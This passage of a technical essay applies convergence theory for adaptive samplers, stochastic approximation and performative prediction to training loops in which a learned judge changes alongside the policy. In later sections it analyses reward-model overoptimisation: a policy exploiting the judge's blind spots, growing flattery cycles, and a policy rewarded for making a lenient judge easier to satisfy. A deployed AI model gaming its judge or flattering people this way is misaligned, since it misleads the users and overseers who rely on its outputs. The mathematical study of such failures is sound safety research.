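½ · (1 − 2/(n+1)) · (1 − 2/(n+2)) · … · (1 − 2/m) = ½ · n(n − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

m must be about seven times n for this to fall below 0.01. That takes another 605 steps from step 100, and about 60,700 more from step 10,000.

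If the flip probability is instead 1/n², starting from n = 2, diminishing adaptation still holds and containment still fails, but the flip probabilities now have a finite sum. The product of the factors 1 − 2/n² converges to 0.217, not to zero, so the probability that the chain is in its starting state converges to (1 + 0.217)/2, or about 0.61. The probability that it never flips is exactly 1/2. Every kernel has the right stationary distribution and the changes between kernels shrink to zero, but the limiting distribution depends on where the chain started, which in a training loop is called locking in.

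The two schedules show that a sampler without containment may or may not reach its target. Łatuszyński and Rosenthal proved what such samplers have in common. Let M^A_ε(x, θ) be the convergence time of the adaptive process itself when it continues from state x and parameter θ. They call an algorithm AdapFail if there is an ε > 0 for which

lim_{M→∞} limsup_{n→∞} P( M^A_ε(X_n, θ_n) > M ) > 0.

However large a time M one allows, the chance that the process needs longer than M to converge does not shrink to zero as the run goes on. By their theorem, an algorithm with diminishing adaptation is AdapFail if and only if containment fails. The proof uses the same frozen window. Late in the run, the adaptive process and its frozen copy stay close together over any fixed number of steps, so if one is slow, the other is too.

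An AdapFail sampler adapts in order to go faster, but it does worse than any fixed kernel that converges, however badly tuned. For any factor, say a thousand, there are arbitrarily late steps at which the adaptive sampler has a non-vanishing probability of needing more than a thousand times as long as the fixed one.

The equivalence depends on diminishing adaptation. If a sampler alternates between a good kernel and one that never moves the chain, containment fails because the second kernel has an infinite convergence time. The sampler still converges, but at half the speed of the good kernel alone.

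Łatuszyński and Rosenthal note that the user can easily control diminishing adaptation, whereas containment is harder to verify. By analogy, a developer who updates the judge by smaller and smaller amounts has ensured only the counterpart of diminishing adaptation. The developer cannot tell from the schedule of judge updates how long the policy would take to converge under each frozen judge. If the policy's learning rate falls too quickly, training could get stuck near its start, as the 1/n² chain does, however good the judges are.

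Roberts and Rosenthal prove that an adaptive chain converges if each kernel converges on its own and adaptation stops at some finite time, with no need to check containment. Chen and Pan's training run, which freezes the judge partway through, has the same structure.

### What makes containment hold

If there are finitely many states and finitely many parameter values, containment always holds, because the longest of the finitely many convergence times bounds them all. The four-state trap therefore satisfies containment and lacks only diminishing adaptation.

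A similar argument works if the pairs of state and parameter form a compact set (in ordinary space, one that is closed and bounded) and the distance ‖P_γⁿ(x, ·) − μ‖ is continuous in x and γ. Each pair then has a small region around it in which one convergence time suffices, and finitely many such regions cover the set. The adaptive Metropolis algorithm fits this case when its target has bounded support. The term s_d·ε·I keeps the covariance from shrinking to zero, and the bounded support keeps it from growing without limit.

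In unbounded spaces, the usual tool is a pair of conditions that all the kernels satisfy with the same constants. They involve a central set C, a function V ≥ 1 that is bounded on C and usually grows with distance from it, and numbers λ < 1, b < ∞ and δ > 0. The drift condition is

E[V(X_{n+1}) | X_n = x, γ_n = γ] ≤ λ·V(x) + b·1_C(x),

where 1_C(x) is 1 inside C and 0 outside. Outside C, every kernel therefore reduces V by at least the factor λ on average. The minorisation condition is that, for every x in C,

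P_γ(x, ·) ≥ δ·ν_γ(·),

where ν_γ is a probability distribution that does not depend on x. From anywhere in C, the chain thus has a chance of at least δ of drawing its next state from ν_γ and so forgetting where it was.

The drift condition keeps the average of V below b/(1 − λ) or its starting value, whichever is larger. If λ = 0.9, b = 2 and the chain starts near the centre, the average stays below 20, and V exceeds 2,000 with probability at most 1% at any given step. Together the two conditions also give the bound ‖P_γⁿ(x, ·) − μ‖ ≤ K·V(x)·ρⁿ, with the same K and ρ < 1 for every kernel. Containment follows because the chain rarely strays far and convergence from any moderate distance takes a bounded time.

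The kernels must share one drift function V. Roberts and Rosenthal's "Stairway to Heaven" example has two kernels on an infinite staircase. Each is stable by itself and has its own drift function, but no single function works for both. After each rejection, the sampler switches to the kernel that continues upwards from its current position. A rejection at height i has a probability of only about 2/i, so the switches become rarer as the chain rises, and diminishing adaptation holds. The chain still escapes to infinity with probability 1, even though its target is concentrated near the bottom.

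One way to avoid requiring a shared drift function is to restrict where adaptation can happen. Craiu, Gray and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of Adversarial Markov Chains, with an Application to Adaptive MCMC Algorithms*, study a process that never moves more than a distance D in one step. The process follows a fixed, convergent kernel outside a bounded set, while inside the set an adversary may make any move up to distance D.

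Surprisingly, this does not always keep the process bounded in probability. In one counterexample, the states form columns at horizontal positions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and in column i the chain typically rises to a height of about i. The feet of the columns all lie in a bounded set. An adversary that controls the chain only at the feet can send it to ever later columns, where it climbs ever higher. Craiu and colleagues prove that the process stays bounded in probability under additional conditions. For example, this holds if the fixed kernel converges geometrically fast and its transition probabilities near the bounded set never exceed a constant multiple of μ. They then use such results to prove that several adaptive samplers converge.

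In *Adapting the Gibbs Sampler*, Chimisov, Łatuszyński and Roberts (2018) require only that kernels with nearby parameters share a drift function. If the parameter set is compact, finitely many drift functions cover it. Adaptation could still switch from one function to another at a point where the new one is very large, so they let the parameter change only while the chain is in a region where all the functions are bounded. They prove that this modified sampler converges, but have no proof for the original version, which may adapt anywhere.

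Andrieu and Moulines control the parameter directly. If it leaves its current permitted set, the algorithm restarts from a fixed region with smaller steps and a larger permitted set. Under suitable conditions, the algorithm restarts only finitely many times.

### Conditions that are easier to check

Green and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the theory of adaptive samplers lagged behind their use. They thought the field lacked a clear result that adaptive samplers are valid, and not much worse than fixed ones, under conditions that are easy to verify. Later work has extended the guarantees in several directions. For example, *Weak convergence of adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2024) gives a law of large numbers for some unbounded functions, while Roberts and Rosenthal's covers only bounded ones.

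Chotard (2026), in *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound*, replaces the two conditions on kernels with conditions on the states and parameters themselves, which are easier to observe:

- For every δ > 0, there is a compact set that contains the pair (X_t, θ_t) with probability at least 1 − δ at every step t.
- The distance between θ_t and θ_{t+1} tends to zero in probability.

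The adaptive sampler converges if each fixed kernel converges to μ and the kernels vary continuously with state and parameter, in a sense that covers common Metropolis samplers. Earlier proofs often assumed that states and parameters stay within a fixed compact set. One can always impose such a limit and make it enormous, but Chotard objects that a proof is misleading if it relies on a boundary the sampler never reaches in practice. The new theorem lets the compact set depend on δ, so the sampler may occasionally go arbitrarily far. It also separates the parameters that determine the kernel from those that only affect the tuning, such as a step counter, which may grow without limit.

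Someone still has to prove the conditions for each sampler, which Chotard calls a difficult problem in itself. For the adaptive Metropolis algorithm on an unbounded space, the paper derives them from the assumption that the mean squared size of the states stays bounded, but does not prove that assumption.

The two-state chains fail the boundedness condition if the permitted flip probabilities are those strictly between 0 and 1, because the schedules 1/n and 1/n² both eventually leave every compact subset of that interval. Adding 0 to the permitted values would fix this, but it would also admit a kernel under which the chain never moves and so never converges.

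## What changes when the judge moves the target

In the samplers described so far, tuning affected whether and how fast a sampler reached its target, but did not change the target. A change in the judge usually does. In the two-answer example with a fixed reference and β = 1, a judge that scores B one point above A gives B a target probability of 0.64. If the judge comes to score A one point above B, B's target probability falls to 0.20. The target stays the same only if the differences between scores stay the same, for instance when the judge raises every score by one point.

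### Matching the sampler to the loop

To apply results about samplers to training loops, we must decide what each part of a sampler corresponds to in the loop. Let θ now denote the parameter that the sampler adapts, and μ_θ the stationary distribution of the kernel P_θ.

| Adaptive sampler | Training loop with a changing judge |
|---|---|
| State X_n | The policy's weights and the optimiser's running averages after n updates |
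| Parameter θ_n | The judge's weights |
| Kernel P_θ | One policy update under judge θ, including the random draw of prompts and answers |
| Stationary distribution μ_θ | The long-run spread of policies if judge θ stayed frozen |
| Convergence time | The number of updates the policy needs to come close to that spread |

In this table, μ_θ is a distribution over policies, not over answers. The loop's target distribution is the average of those policies' answer probabilities. The probability that the policy gives answer B is a bounded function of the state, so theorems about averages of bounded functions apply to it.

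The correspondence is most natural when the judge is a separate model. When the policy grades itself, X_n and θ_n contain the same weights. One can still define P_θ by imagining a saved copy of the policy as the judge, but the parameter then moves as fast as the state. A convergence proof that treats the judge as fixed for a while works only if, during that time, the policy approaches its target and the actual judge barely changes. With shared weights, both can happen only if the policy is already near its target or if changes in its weights barely affect its grading.

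### A theorem for kernels with different targets

In *Convergence of Adaptive and Interacting Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms*, Fort, Moulines and Priouret (2011) proved a convergence theorem in which each kernel may have its own stationary distribution. They measure the difference between two kernels by D(θ, θ′) = sup_x ‖P_θ(x, ·) − P_θ′(x, ·)‖ and make two assumptions.

- **A1.** Every kernel P_θ has a stationary distribution μ_θ.
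- **A2.** For every ε > 0 there are window lengths r(n), which never decrease and satisfy r(n)/n → 0, such that, with m = n − r(n),

(a) limsup_{n→∞} E‖P_{θ_m}^{r(n)}(X_m, ·) − μ_{θ_m}‖ ≤ ε, and

(b) Σ_{j=0}^{r(n)−1} E[D(θ_{m+j}, θ_m)] → 0.

Part (a) means if the kernel stopped changing at step m, the chain would be close to that kernel's stationary distribution by step n. Part (b) means the actual kernel stays close to the step-m kernel between steps m and n.

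Under A1 and A2, if the average of a bounded function f under the current target, μ_{θ_n}(f), converges with probability 1 to a constant α, then the expected value of f(X_n) also converges to α (their Theorem 2.1). Corollary 2.2 applies this to whole distributions. If the targets μ_{θ_n} converge weakly to μ with probability 1, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function converges, then E[f(X_n)] → μ(f) for every such function.

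The Roberts–Rosenthal containment condition implies part (a), with a window of constant length. For such a window, part (b) reduces to diminishing adaptation. The newer theorem also allows convergence times to grow during the run, as long as adaptation slows enough to compensate.

Fort and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state chain that stays put at step n with probability n^(−1/4) and otherwise flips. If the kernel were frozen at step 10,000, the chain would need 18 steps to come within 0.01 of its target. If it were frozen at step 100 million, the chain would need 194. Because this time keeps growing, containment fails. But a window of n^(1/3) steps, about 21 and 464 at those two points, grows faster than the convergence time, and the kernel changes so little within the window that A2 holds. The earlier chain that flips with probability 1/n converges, but the theorem doesn't cover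 it because its windows would have to grow in proportion to n.

The length of the window determines how fast the kernel may change. If each step changes the kernel by at most δ, the sum in part (b) is at most about r²δ/2. Keeping this bound below 0.01 requires δ to be below 0.000002 for a window of 100 steps and below 0.00000002 for a window of 1,000. The bound is again conservative, but under it, if a policy takes ten times as long to converge, the judge must change a hundred times more slowly.

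### Tracking, settling and where the loop ends up

The proof freezes the kernel for a window, as Roberts and Rosenthal's does, but it also has to account for the error from the distance between the target at the start of the window and the limit of the targets. A2 makes the errors from kernel change and unfinished convergence vanish whether or not the targets converge, so under A1 and A2 the policy tracks its moving target. The theorem separately assumes that the targets converge.

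An example shows why this hypothesis is needed. Suppose that at step n a chain keeps its current answer with probability 1/2 and otherwise draws a new one, choosing B with probability 0.5 + 0.3 sin(ln n), which is also the target probability of B. The target moves by at most about 0.3/n per step, so diminishing adaptation holds, and any frozen kernel comes within 0.01 of its target in seven steps. At step 1,000, the chain's probability of being at B lags behind the target by less than 0.001. But the target keeps swinging between 0.2 and 0.8, and the chain's probability of B swings with it. Each full cycle takes about 535 times as long as all the steps before it, so most observers would conclude that the loop had settled.

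The theorem also requires the limit α to be the same in every run. In a loop that locks in, each run's targets may converge, but to a limit that depends on early noise. The tracking part of the proof still applies, so each run follows its own targets, but the theorem does not establish a limit shared by all runs.

Fort and colleagues prove that if the kernels P_{θ_n} converge weakly to a kernel P_{θ*}, their targets converge to that kernel's target, provided the kernels vary smoothly with the state and their convergence constants stay bounded. They apply this result to interacting tempering, a method for sampling a distribution μ with several separate peaks. An auxiliary chain samples a flattened version of μ, proportional to μ^(1/T) with T > 1, so it can cross between peaks more easily. The main chain usually makes ordinary moves, but with a fixed probability it proposes a jump to a randomly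 chosen past state of the auxiliary chain.

The parameter θ_n here is the auxiliary chain's record of past states. While the record is incomplete, the main chain's kernel has a stationary distribution that differs from μ and usually has no known formula. As the record approaches the flattened distribution, the kernel approaches one that leaves μ unchanged. Fort and colleagues prove that the main chain then converges to μ, which earlier authors had found hard to prove. Fort and colleagues also consider two published proofs for related samplers inadequate.

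In this sampler, the auxiliary chain supplies states to the main chain but receives nothing from it, so one can prove that the auxiliary chain settles without considering the main chain. Brockwell, Del Moral and Doucet (2010), in *Sequentially Interacting Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods*, use the same arrangement for a series of chains, each of which draws proposals from the history of the one before it. They prove that every chain converges to a target fixed in advance, with errors in the running averages that shrink as one over the square root of the number of iterations. By analogy, a judge that learns only from human ratings of answers unrelated to the policy can settle by itself, and the policy can then follow it. If the judge instead learns from the policy's answers, it settles only if the policy does, so the two cannot be analyzed separately.

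One-way flow also lets us calculate how much noise a moving target adds. Fort, Moulines and colleagues (2011), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive and Interacting Markov Chains*, split the error of a running average into two parts: the chain's deviation from its current target and the current target's deviation from the final one. If the chain's states don't influence the parameters, the total variance is the sum of the variances of the two parts. The variance from the target's movement is zero when all kernels share one target. Otherwise it remains, even if the chain tracks its current target closely. A judge trained on the policy's answers violates the condition that states don't influence parameters, so the total variance may not equal that sum.

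Performative prediction offers conditions under which retraining settles in loops with feedback in both directions. The standard condition, as Hardt summarises it, is that the data distribution responds only weakly to the model's parameters, relative to the curvature of the loss. This resembles a feedback gain below 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that any online algorithm with sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, converges to performative stability. But what is stable can be a mixture that chooses randomly among many models, so the individual models may keep changing.

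Neither kind of result ensures that the resting point is good. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), it is relatively easy to show that most systems in which a prediction influences its own outcome have a fixed point where the prediction comes true, but such a point can score arbitrarily badly. Interacting tempering avoids this problem because its designers chose a limiting kernel that preserves μ. A training loop has no comparable guarantee that the judge's final scores will favour correct answers, unless something outside the loop determines those scores.

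### When the noise depends on the parameters

Stochastic approximation treats the same feedback as a property of the noise. In the basic Robbins–Monro setting the noise averages zero given the past. When a judge learns from the policy's answers, successive observations depend on one another, and their distribution changes with the judge. Benveniste, Métivier and Priouret treated such processes in a 1990 book, *Adaptive Algorithms and Stochastic Approximations*. The recursion becomes

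θ_{n+1} = θ_n + a_{n+1} H(θ_n, X_{n+1}), with X_{n+1} drawn from P_{θ_n}(X_n, ·),

where H is the update that one observation produces. The averaged differential equation is dθ/ds = h(θ), with

h(θ) = ∫ H(θ, x) μ_θ(dx).

The parameter appears twice in this integral because it affects both the update and the distribution of the data. In the adaptive Metropolis algorithm, the average is always over the same μ, so the parameter appears only in H.

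Suppose a judge keeps a running estimate θ of how often good answers end with a summary, and learns it from the policy's latest answers. The policy writes more summaries when the judge expects them, at a rate of 0.07 + 0.9θ. Then

h(θ) = 0.07 + 0.9θ − θ = 0.1 × (0.7 − θ).

If the policy wrote summaries at a fixed rate of 0.7, h would be 0.7 − θ. The feedback leaves the resting point at 0.7 but makes the pull towards it ten times weaker. With steps of 1/t, the expected error now falls as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many steps. Steps of 10/t restore a decay of about 1/t once the steps are small, but they add more noise. Li and Wai (2021) analyse a feedback loop of this general kind in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, where the people supplying the data react to the model and remember its earlier versions. Li and Wai show that the expected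 squared distance to the performatively stable solution falls in proportion to 1/k after k iterations.

*Stability of Stochastic Approximation under Verifiable Conditions* (Andrieu, Moulines and Priouret, 2005) gives a general convergence theorem for noise that depends on the parameters. The theorem requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity w(θ) that falls along the averaged path everywhere outside a certain set. The parameters then converge to that set. With a frozen judge and a fixed reference, the negative of the training objective F is a natural candidate for w. With a changing judge, there may be no such function. If the policy and judge move in a cycle, w would have to be lower after a full turn than at the start, which is impossible because the parameters are back at the same point. Where a Lyapunov function does exist, the set may contain several separate resting points, so the theorem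 does not rule out lock-in.

The parameters must also stay bounded. The simplest remedy is to move them back whenever they leave a fixed region, but the right region is hard to choose in advance. Andrieu and Moulines, working on samplers, instead restart with a larger region and smaller steps whenever the parameters leave the current region. Andrieu and colleagues do the same, and also restart whenever a single step exceeds a shrinking limit. They prove that the probability of k restarts falls faster than any exponential in k. *Markovian stochastic approximation with expanding projections* (2011) replaces restarts with projections onto regions that grow on a chosen schedule. Such modifications are common in this field. *On the stability of some controlled Markov chains* (2012) finds only two earlier results that establish stability for the unmodified recursion, one in a particular scenario.

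Language-model training has looser versions of these safeguards. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes an online loop that updates a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy together, clips the policy gradient and pulls the policy's weights towards an anchor. Clipping limits the gradient that enters an update, and the pull discourages large moves away from the anchor. But the clipping threshold would have to shrink over time to serve as the theorem's step limit, and the pull keeps the weights bounded only if the anchor stays bounded.

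### How far the theorems carry over to language models

No published work appears to apply the adaptive-sampler theorems directly to a language-model training loop with a changing judge, so extending them to that case is an inference. Fu and colleagues proved their theorem directly about a self-rewarding loop, but they used a different method and assumed that the policy's most probable answer keeps a minimum probability and a minimum lead over other answers in every round.

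The most closely related uses of Markov chain theory leave the model unchanged. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) repeatedly pick a question and resample its answer given the current answers to all the others. Under conditions that in-context learning meets only approximately, this chain has a single stationary distribution, which favours sets of answers that make one another likely. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) also uses a language model's conditional probabilities as a transition kernel. These probabilities may be inconsistent with one another, so the stationary distribution is a compromise among them with no explicit formula. The stationary distribution is fixed in both methods, whereas retraining a judge moves the target.

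Real training schedules fit the step-size conditions poorly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) alternated between retraining a reward model and training a policy for four rounds, with 6,000 policy steps per round at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In one variant the judge learned from all the preference labels collected so far, so new labels made up 1/t of its data in round t. This is the same slowdown as in the adaptive Metropolis algorithm, but a quarter of the data was still new in the last round. Pooling the labels gave much higher scores from the larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. However, it also gave the judge up to four times as much data, so the experiment does not show that slower change caused the improvement.

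Theorems for constant step sizes match these schedules better, but the available ones may not cover feedback between the judge and the policy. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) gives error bounds for finite runs, but it assumes that the Markov noise comes from an outside process that does not depend on the parameters, which is false when the judge is trained on the policy's answers.

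It is also unclear whether policy training has a well-defined target for each judge. A Metropolis sampler's rule for accepting moves preserves its target. The ideal regularised update with a fixed reference also has a target and reaches it in one step from any policy, so tracking is automatic and only the judge's movement matters. Gradient training is slower and may produce different policies from different starting points. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original model was robust, whereas runs from other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. When training instead starts from a blend of earlier policies, the KL penalty is also measured from that blend, so the starting policy affects the target as well as the path. In both cases, the result of 6,000 training steps depends on more than the judge.

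Finally, the chain can converge from any starting point only if it can return to every region that matters. A policy learns about an answer only when it samples that answer. If a prompt comes up four times with 16 samples each, an answer with probability 0.01 has a 47% chance of appearing at least once, and an answer with probability 0.0001 has a 0.6% chance. A softmax policy never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the answer could in principle return, but this may take far longer than the run. The ideal update would restore such an answer as soon as the judge began to favour it, because the formula multiplies the reference probability, not the current one. An update based on the policy's own samples gives the answer no direct push until the policy samples it.

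## How fast the judge may change relative to the policy

In the sampler theorems, the limit on how fast the judge may change depends on how long the policy takes to reach its target. Two-timescale stochastic approximation instead gives the policy and the judge separate step sizes and lets the ratio between them tend to zero. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) analyses such schemes using a differential equation with a fast part and a slow part.

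### A slow judge and a fast policy

Let x_n be the policy's parameters and y_n the judge's, with updates

x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n · [f(x_n, y_n) + noise]

y_{n+1} = y_n + b_n · [g(x_n, y_n) + noise].

The policy's step size a_n and the judge's step size b_n both satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and b_n/a_n → 0. For example, a_n = n^(−0.75) and b_n = 1/n meet these requirements. Around update 10,000, the policy's steps add up to 1 over about 1,000 updates, while the judge's add up to 0.1. Around update 100 million, the policy's steps take a million updates to add up to 1, while the judge's add up to only 0.01. The policy therefore gets ever closer to settling under each judge before that judge changes much.

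The convergence theorem makes four further assumptions:

- The functions f and g are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at most in proportion to changes in x and y.
- For every frozen judge y, the equation dx/dt = f(x, y) has a single resting point H(y) and reaches it from every start. H is Lipschitz too.
- The reduced equation dy/dt = g(H(y), y), in which the policy has already responded, has a single resting point y* and reaches it from every start.
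- The noise averages zero given the past, its variance is under control, and x_n and y_n stay bounded.

Then, with probability 1, the distance between x_n and H(y_n) tends to zero and (x_n, y_n) converges to (H(y*), y*). Boundedness is often the hardest of these conditions to check. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) showed that, for ordinary single-timescale recursions, boundedness follows if an associated differential equation is stable at the origin.

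*Decoupled Functional Central Limit Theorems for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, by Han, Li and colleagues, gives conditions under which the policy and the judge each have their own error rate. The policy's mean squared distance from H(y_n) is of order a_n, and the judge's mean squared distance from y* is of order b_n. The main extra condition is strong monotonicity, which means that the pull towards each resting point must grow at least in proportion to the distance from it.

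Changing the judge slowly lets the policy track it, but does not guarantee that the judge approaches the standard s. In the linear model of policy and judge, H(y) = y and the reduced equation is dy/dt = −b(1 − c)(y − s), so however slowly the judge changes, it approaches s only if the feedback gain c is below 1.

In other loops the ratio of speeds does decide the outcome. Suppose x measures how strongly the policy shows some bad habit and y how strongly the judge rewards it. The judge trains partly on its own verdicts, so its preference feeds on itself, while human corrections push the preference down in proportion to how much of the habit people see:

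dx/dt = a(y − x)

dy/dt = b(y − 2x)

This system has trace b − a and determinant ab, so it returns to zero exactly when a > b. If the policy is faster, the habit shows up quickly and the corrections outweigh the judge's self-reinforcement. If the judge is faster, its preference outgrows the corrections, and both variables move further and further from zero.

### Which assumptions a language-model loop meets

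With a fixed reference, the ideal regularised update gives a unique policy for each judge. If there are two answers, A and B, the log-odds of B equal the reference log-odds plus β times the judge's score difference between B and A. The map H from judge to policy is therefore Lipschitz, and a larger β makes it steeper. A rolling reference breaks the Lipschitz assumption. The log-odds then keep moving without limit under a frozen judge, and the answer the policy converges to switches abruptly when the judge's scores for A and B cross.

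Gradient training of a network may not produce a unique response to each judge. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the policy's starting point in each round seemed to affect where it ended up. But the judges in those runs also differed, because they learned from different policies' answers, so this evidence is only suggestive. The thesis *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) weakens the requirement of a unique response by allowing the fast equation to have several local attractors. That is more realistic for a network, but the starting model may then determine which attractor the policy follows, so lock-in remains possible.

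Which noise assumption holds depends on where the training data come from. If the policy generates fresh answers for every update, the sampling error averages to zero given the current weights, and the basic theorem covers it. If the updates use stored answers from earlier policies, successive errors depend on one another. *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise* (Karmakar and Bhatnagar, 2015) gave the first proof of convergence with such noise in both recursions. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) adds bounds for finite runs, but lets the noise depend only on the slow variable. Its bounds therefore don't cover stored answers when the judge is the slow variable, because those answers depend on the policy, which is the fast one.

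If the judge shares the policy's weights or is a vote over the policy's current answers, it has no step size of its own, so a developer cannot make it change more slowly than the policy unless they compute the verdicts from a saved copy.

### A fast judge and a slow policy

The theorem also applies when the judge changes quickly and the policy slowly. The judge must then have a unique response Y(x) to each fixed policy x, and the policy follows the reduced equation. The judge trained on its own verdicts has no such response, because its preference diverges even when the policy is held fixed.

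Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study this order, with a judge trained nearly to convergence between policy updates. They assume that the judge's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a unique response. A linear judge with a quadratic penalty on its weights meets this assumption, but a neural network generally does not. If R(x, y) is the policy's regularised reward, its full derivative is

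dR(x, Y(x))/dx = ∂R/∂x + (∂R/∂y) · Y′(x).

Ordinary training uses the first term and drops the second, which measures how the policy's answers change the judge's next verdicts. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this omission lets the policy exploit the judge's blind spots, and retraining the judge on the resulting answers then reinforces its errors. In their small-network experiments, this was especially likely when the judge was too simple to represent the true utility. They approximated the missing term with a penalty, and training Llama-3.2-1B with it produced better responses than standard iterative training.

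Whether the missing term helps depends on the labels. Training with squared error moves each of the judge's scores towards its label. If the labels are accurate, retraining lowers the scores of overrated answers, so the missing term discourages the policy from writing them. If the labels are higher than the judge's current scores, as they might be under lenient self-grading, retraining raises the scores, and the missing term rewards the policy for making the judge more lenient.

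### Opposed objectives can circle forever

A judge that keeps learning to penalise whatever the policy exploits is in effect the policy's opponent. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows that when the policy is over-optimising and some local conditions hold, an ordinary gradient step on the policy also increases the judge's loss. The paper therefore treats training as a minimax game in which the policy finds answers that expose the judge's weaknesses and the judge learns to correct them.

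A two-variable example isolates the difficulty. Let x be the amount of flattery in the policy's answers, measured from the right amount, and y the reward the judge gives for extra flattery. The policy adds flattery while the judge rewards it, and the judge turns against flattery while there is too much:

x_{t+1} = x_t + h·y_t

y_{t+1} = y_t − h·x_t

Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the distance from the centre grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 2.7 over 200 steps, while the pair circles the centre once every 63 steps. Flattery averages close to zero over a full turn, so a developer who looked only at averages could miss the growing swings.

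Slowing the judge slows the growth but does not stop it. If the policy keeps its step of 0.1 and the judge's step is reduced to 0.001, growth by a factor of about 2.7 takes 20,000 steps instead of 200. The two-timescale theorem does not apply because the policy has no resting point when the judge is frozen. For any nonzero y, x moves in one direction forever.

If both step sizes shrink together as 1/t, their squares have a finite sum, so the distance levels off at about 1.92 times its starting value. The steps themselves have an infinite sum, so the pair keeps circling forever, although each turn takes far longer than the last.

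A pull on the policy towards zero changes the outcome:

x_{t+1} = x_t + h·(y_t − τ·x_t)

Under a frozen judge the policy now settles at y/τ, and the judge decays to zero under the reduced equation dy/dt = −y/τ. In continuous time, any positive τ is enough for convergence. With steps of h = 0.1, τ must exceed 0.1 for the pull to outweigh the growth caused by finite steps. At τ = 0.5, the distance falls to about 2% of its initial value in 200 steps. A KL penalty supplies this kind of pull only if its reference is fixed rather than rolling.

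### Alternating full retraining

In many loops, developers repeatedly train the judge to completion on the current policy's answers and then train the policy to completion, rather than updating both in small steps. Each round applies a map G from the old policy to the new one, and the question is whether applying G repeatedly converges.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues answered this for a model θ that is retrained on the data distribution D(θ) its own deployment produces. Their condition uses three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move: the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′), the least average distance one must shift probability to turn one into the other, is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The smoothness κ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data and the parameters. The strong convexity γ is the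 least curvature of the loss, so the loss rises at least quadratically away from its minimum. They proved that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εκ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

Changing the model by an amount d moves the data by at most εd, which changes the gradient at the old minimum by at most εκd. If the loss has curvature γ, its new minimum is therefore at most εκd/γ from the old one. When εκ/γ < 1, retraining is a contraction and converges to a single stable point from any starting point. Reducing the model's distance from that point to less than 1% of its initial value takes seven rounds when the ratio is 0.5 and 44 rounds when it is 0.9.

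All three constants matter. Without strong convexity, retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity. If the data jump when θ crosses a threshold, there may be no stable point. With finite samples, the paper's guarantee requires εκ/γ < 1/2 and ensures only that the model ends up near the stable point. The required number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension of a data point, so the guarantee is no practical guide for text. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reduces the sampling noise by discarding the early rounds and averaging the later models.

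For the regularised update with two answers, let x be the policy's log-odds, measured from the resting point, and suppose that retraining the judge changes the score difference by k for each unit of x. Fully retraining the policy then gives x_{t+1} = βk·x_t, so the loop converges if βk lies between −1 and 1. A stronger KL penalty means a smaller β, so the loop converges for a wider range of k.

The sign of k determines whether slowing the judge can help. Suppose βk = −1.5, so that the judge overcorrects. With full retraining, each round reverses the sign of the policy's error and multiplies its size by 1.5. If the judge moves only a fraction η of the way to its fully retrained state, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5η, and the loop converges for any positive η below 0.8. At βk = +1.5, the judge reinforces the error and the factor becomes 1 + 0.5η. This exceeds 1 for every positive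 η, so slowing the judge only makes the error grow more slowly.

Data that the model cannot influence reduce the gain. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if such data make up at least a share α of every round, the condition relaxes to (1 − α)εκ/γ < 1. A loop with εκ/γ = 1.5 would need more than a third of its data to be beyond the model's influence.

A policy can converge to a stable point without making the best use of its influence. *Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), where predictions match the frequencies they produce, but squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, these values are about 0.14 and 0.25.

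When X = 1, the optimal model predicts heads with probability 0.75, although the true probability is 0.675. It is overconfident, but it has the lower error because its predictions make the coin more predictable. Similarly, a policy that is optimal in this sense could make its judge easier to satisfy. If the loss also changes at a rate of at most L as the data move, the distance between the two points is at most 2Lε/γ.

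### Convergence proofs for online alignment

A few recent theorems concern language-model alignment itself, and most treat it as bilevel optimisation, in which an inner problem fits the judge to the policy's answers and an outer problem trains the policy on the fitted judge. *SAIL* (2024) removes the inner problem using the identity behind DPO, which replaces the reward with the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's. The judge then adjusts exactly and immediately to every change in the policy, so this is an extreme case of a fast judge.

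Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, found that the resulting objective is guaranteed to be strongly concave, with a single peak, only near the starting model. This region has radius 0.174β. At β = 10, a KL coefficient of 0.1, the radius is 1.74, and the log-odds between two answers change by at most about 3.5 within the region. They add a penalty γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the arguments in the opposite order from usual. They prove that if γ is large enough, the objective is strongly concave on the whole permitted set, and that the number of samples needed to get within δ of its maximum grows roughly as (1/δ) log(1/δ).

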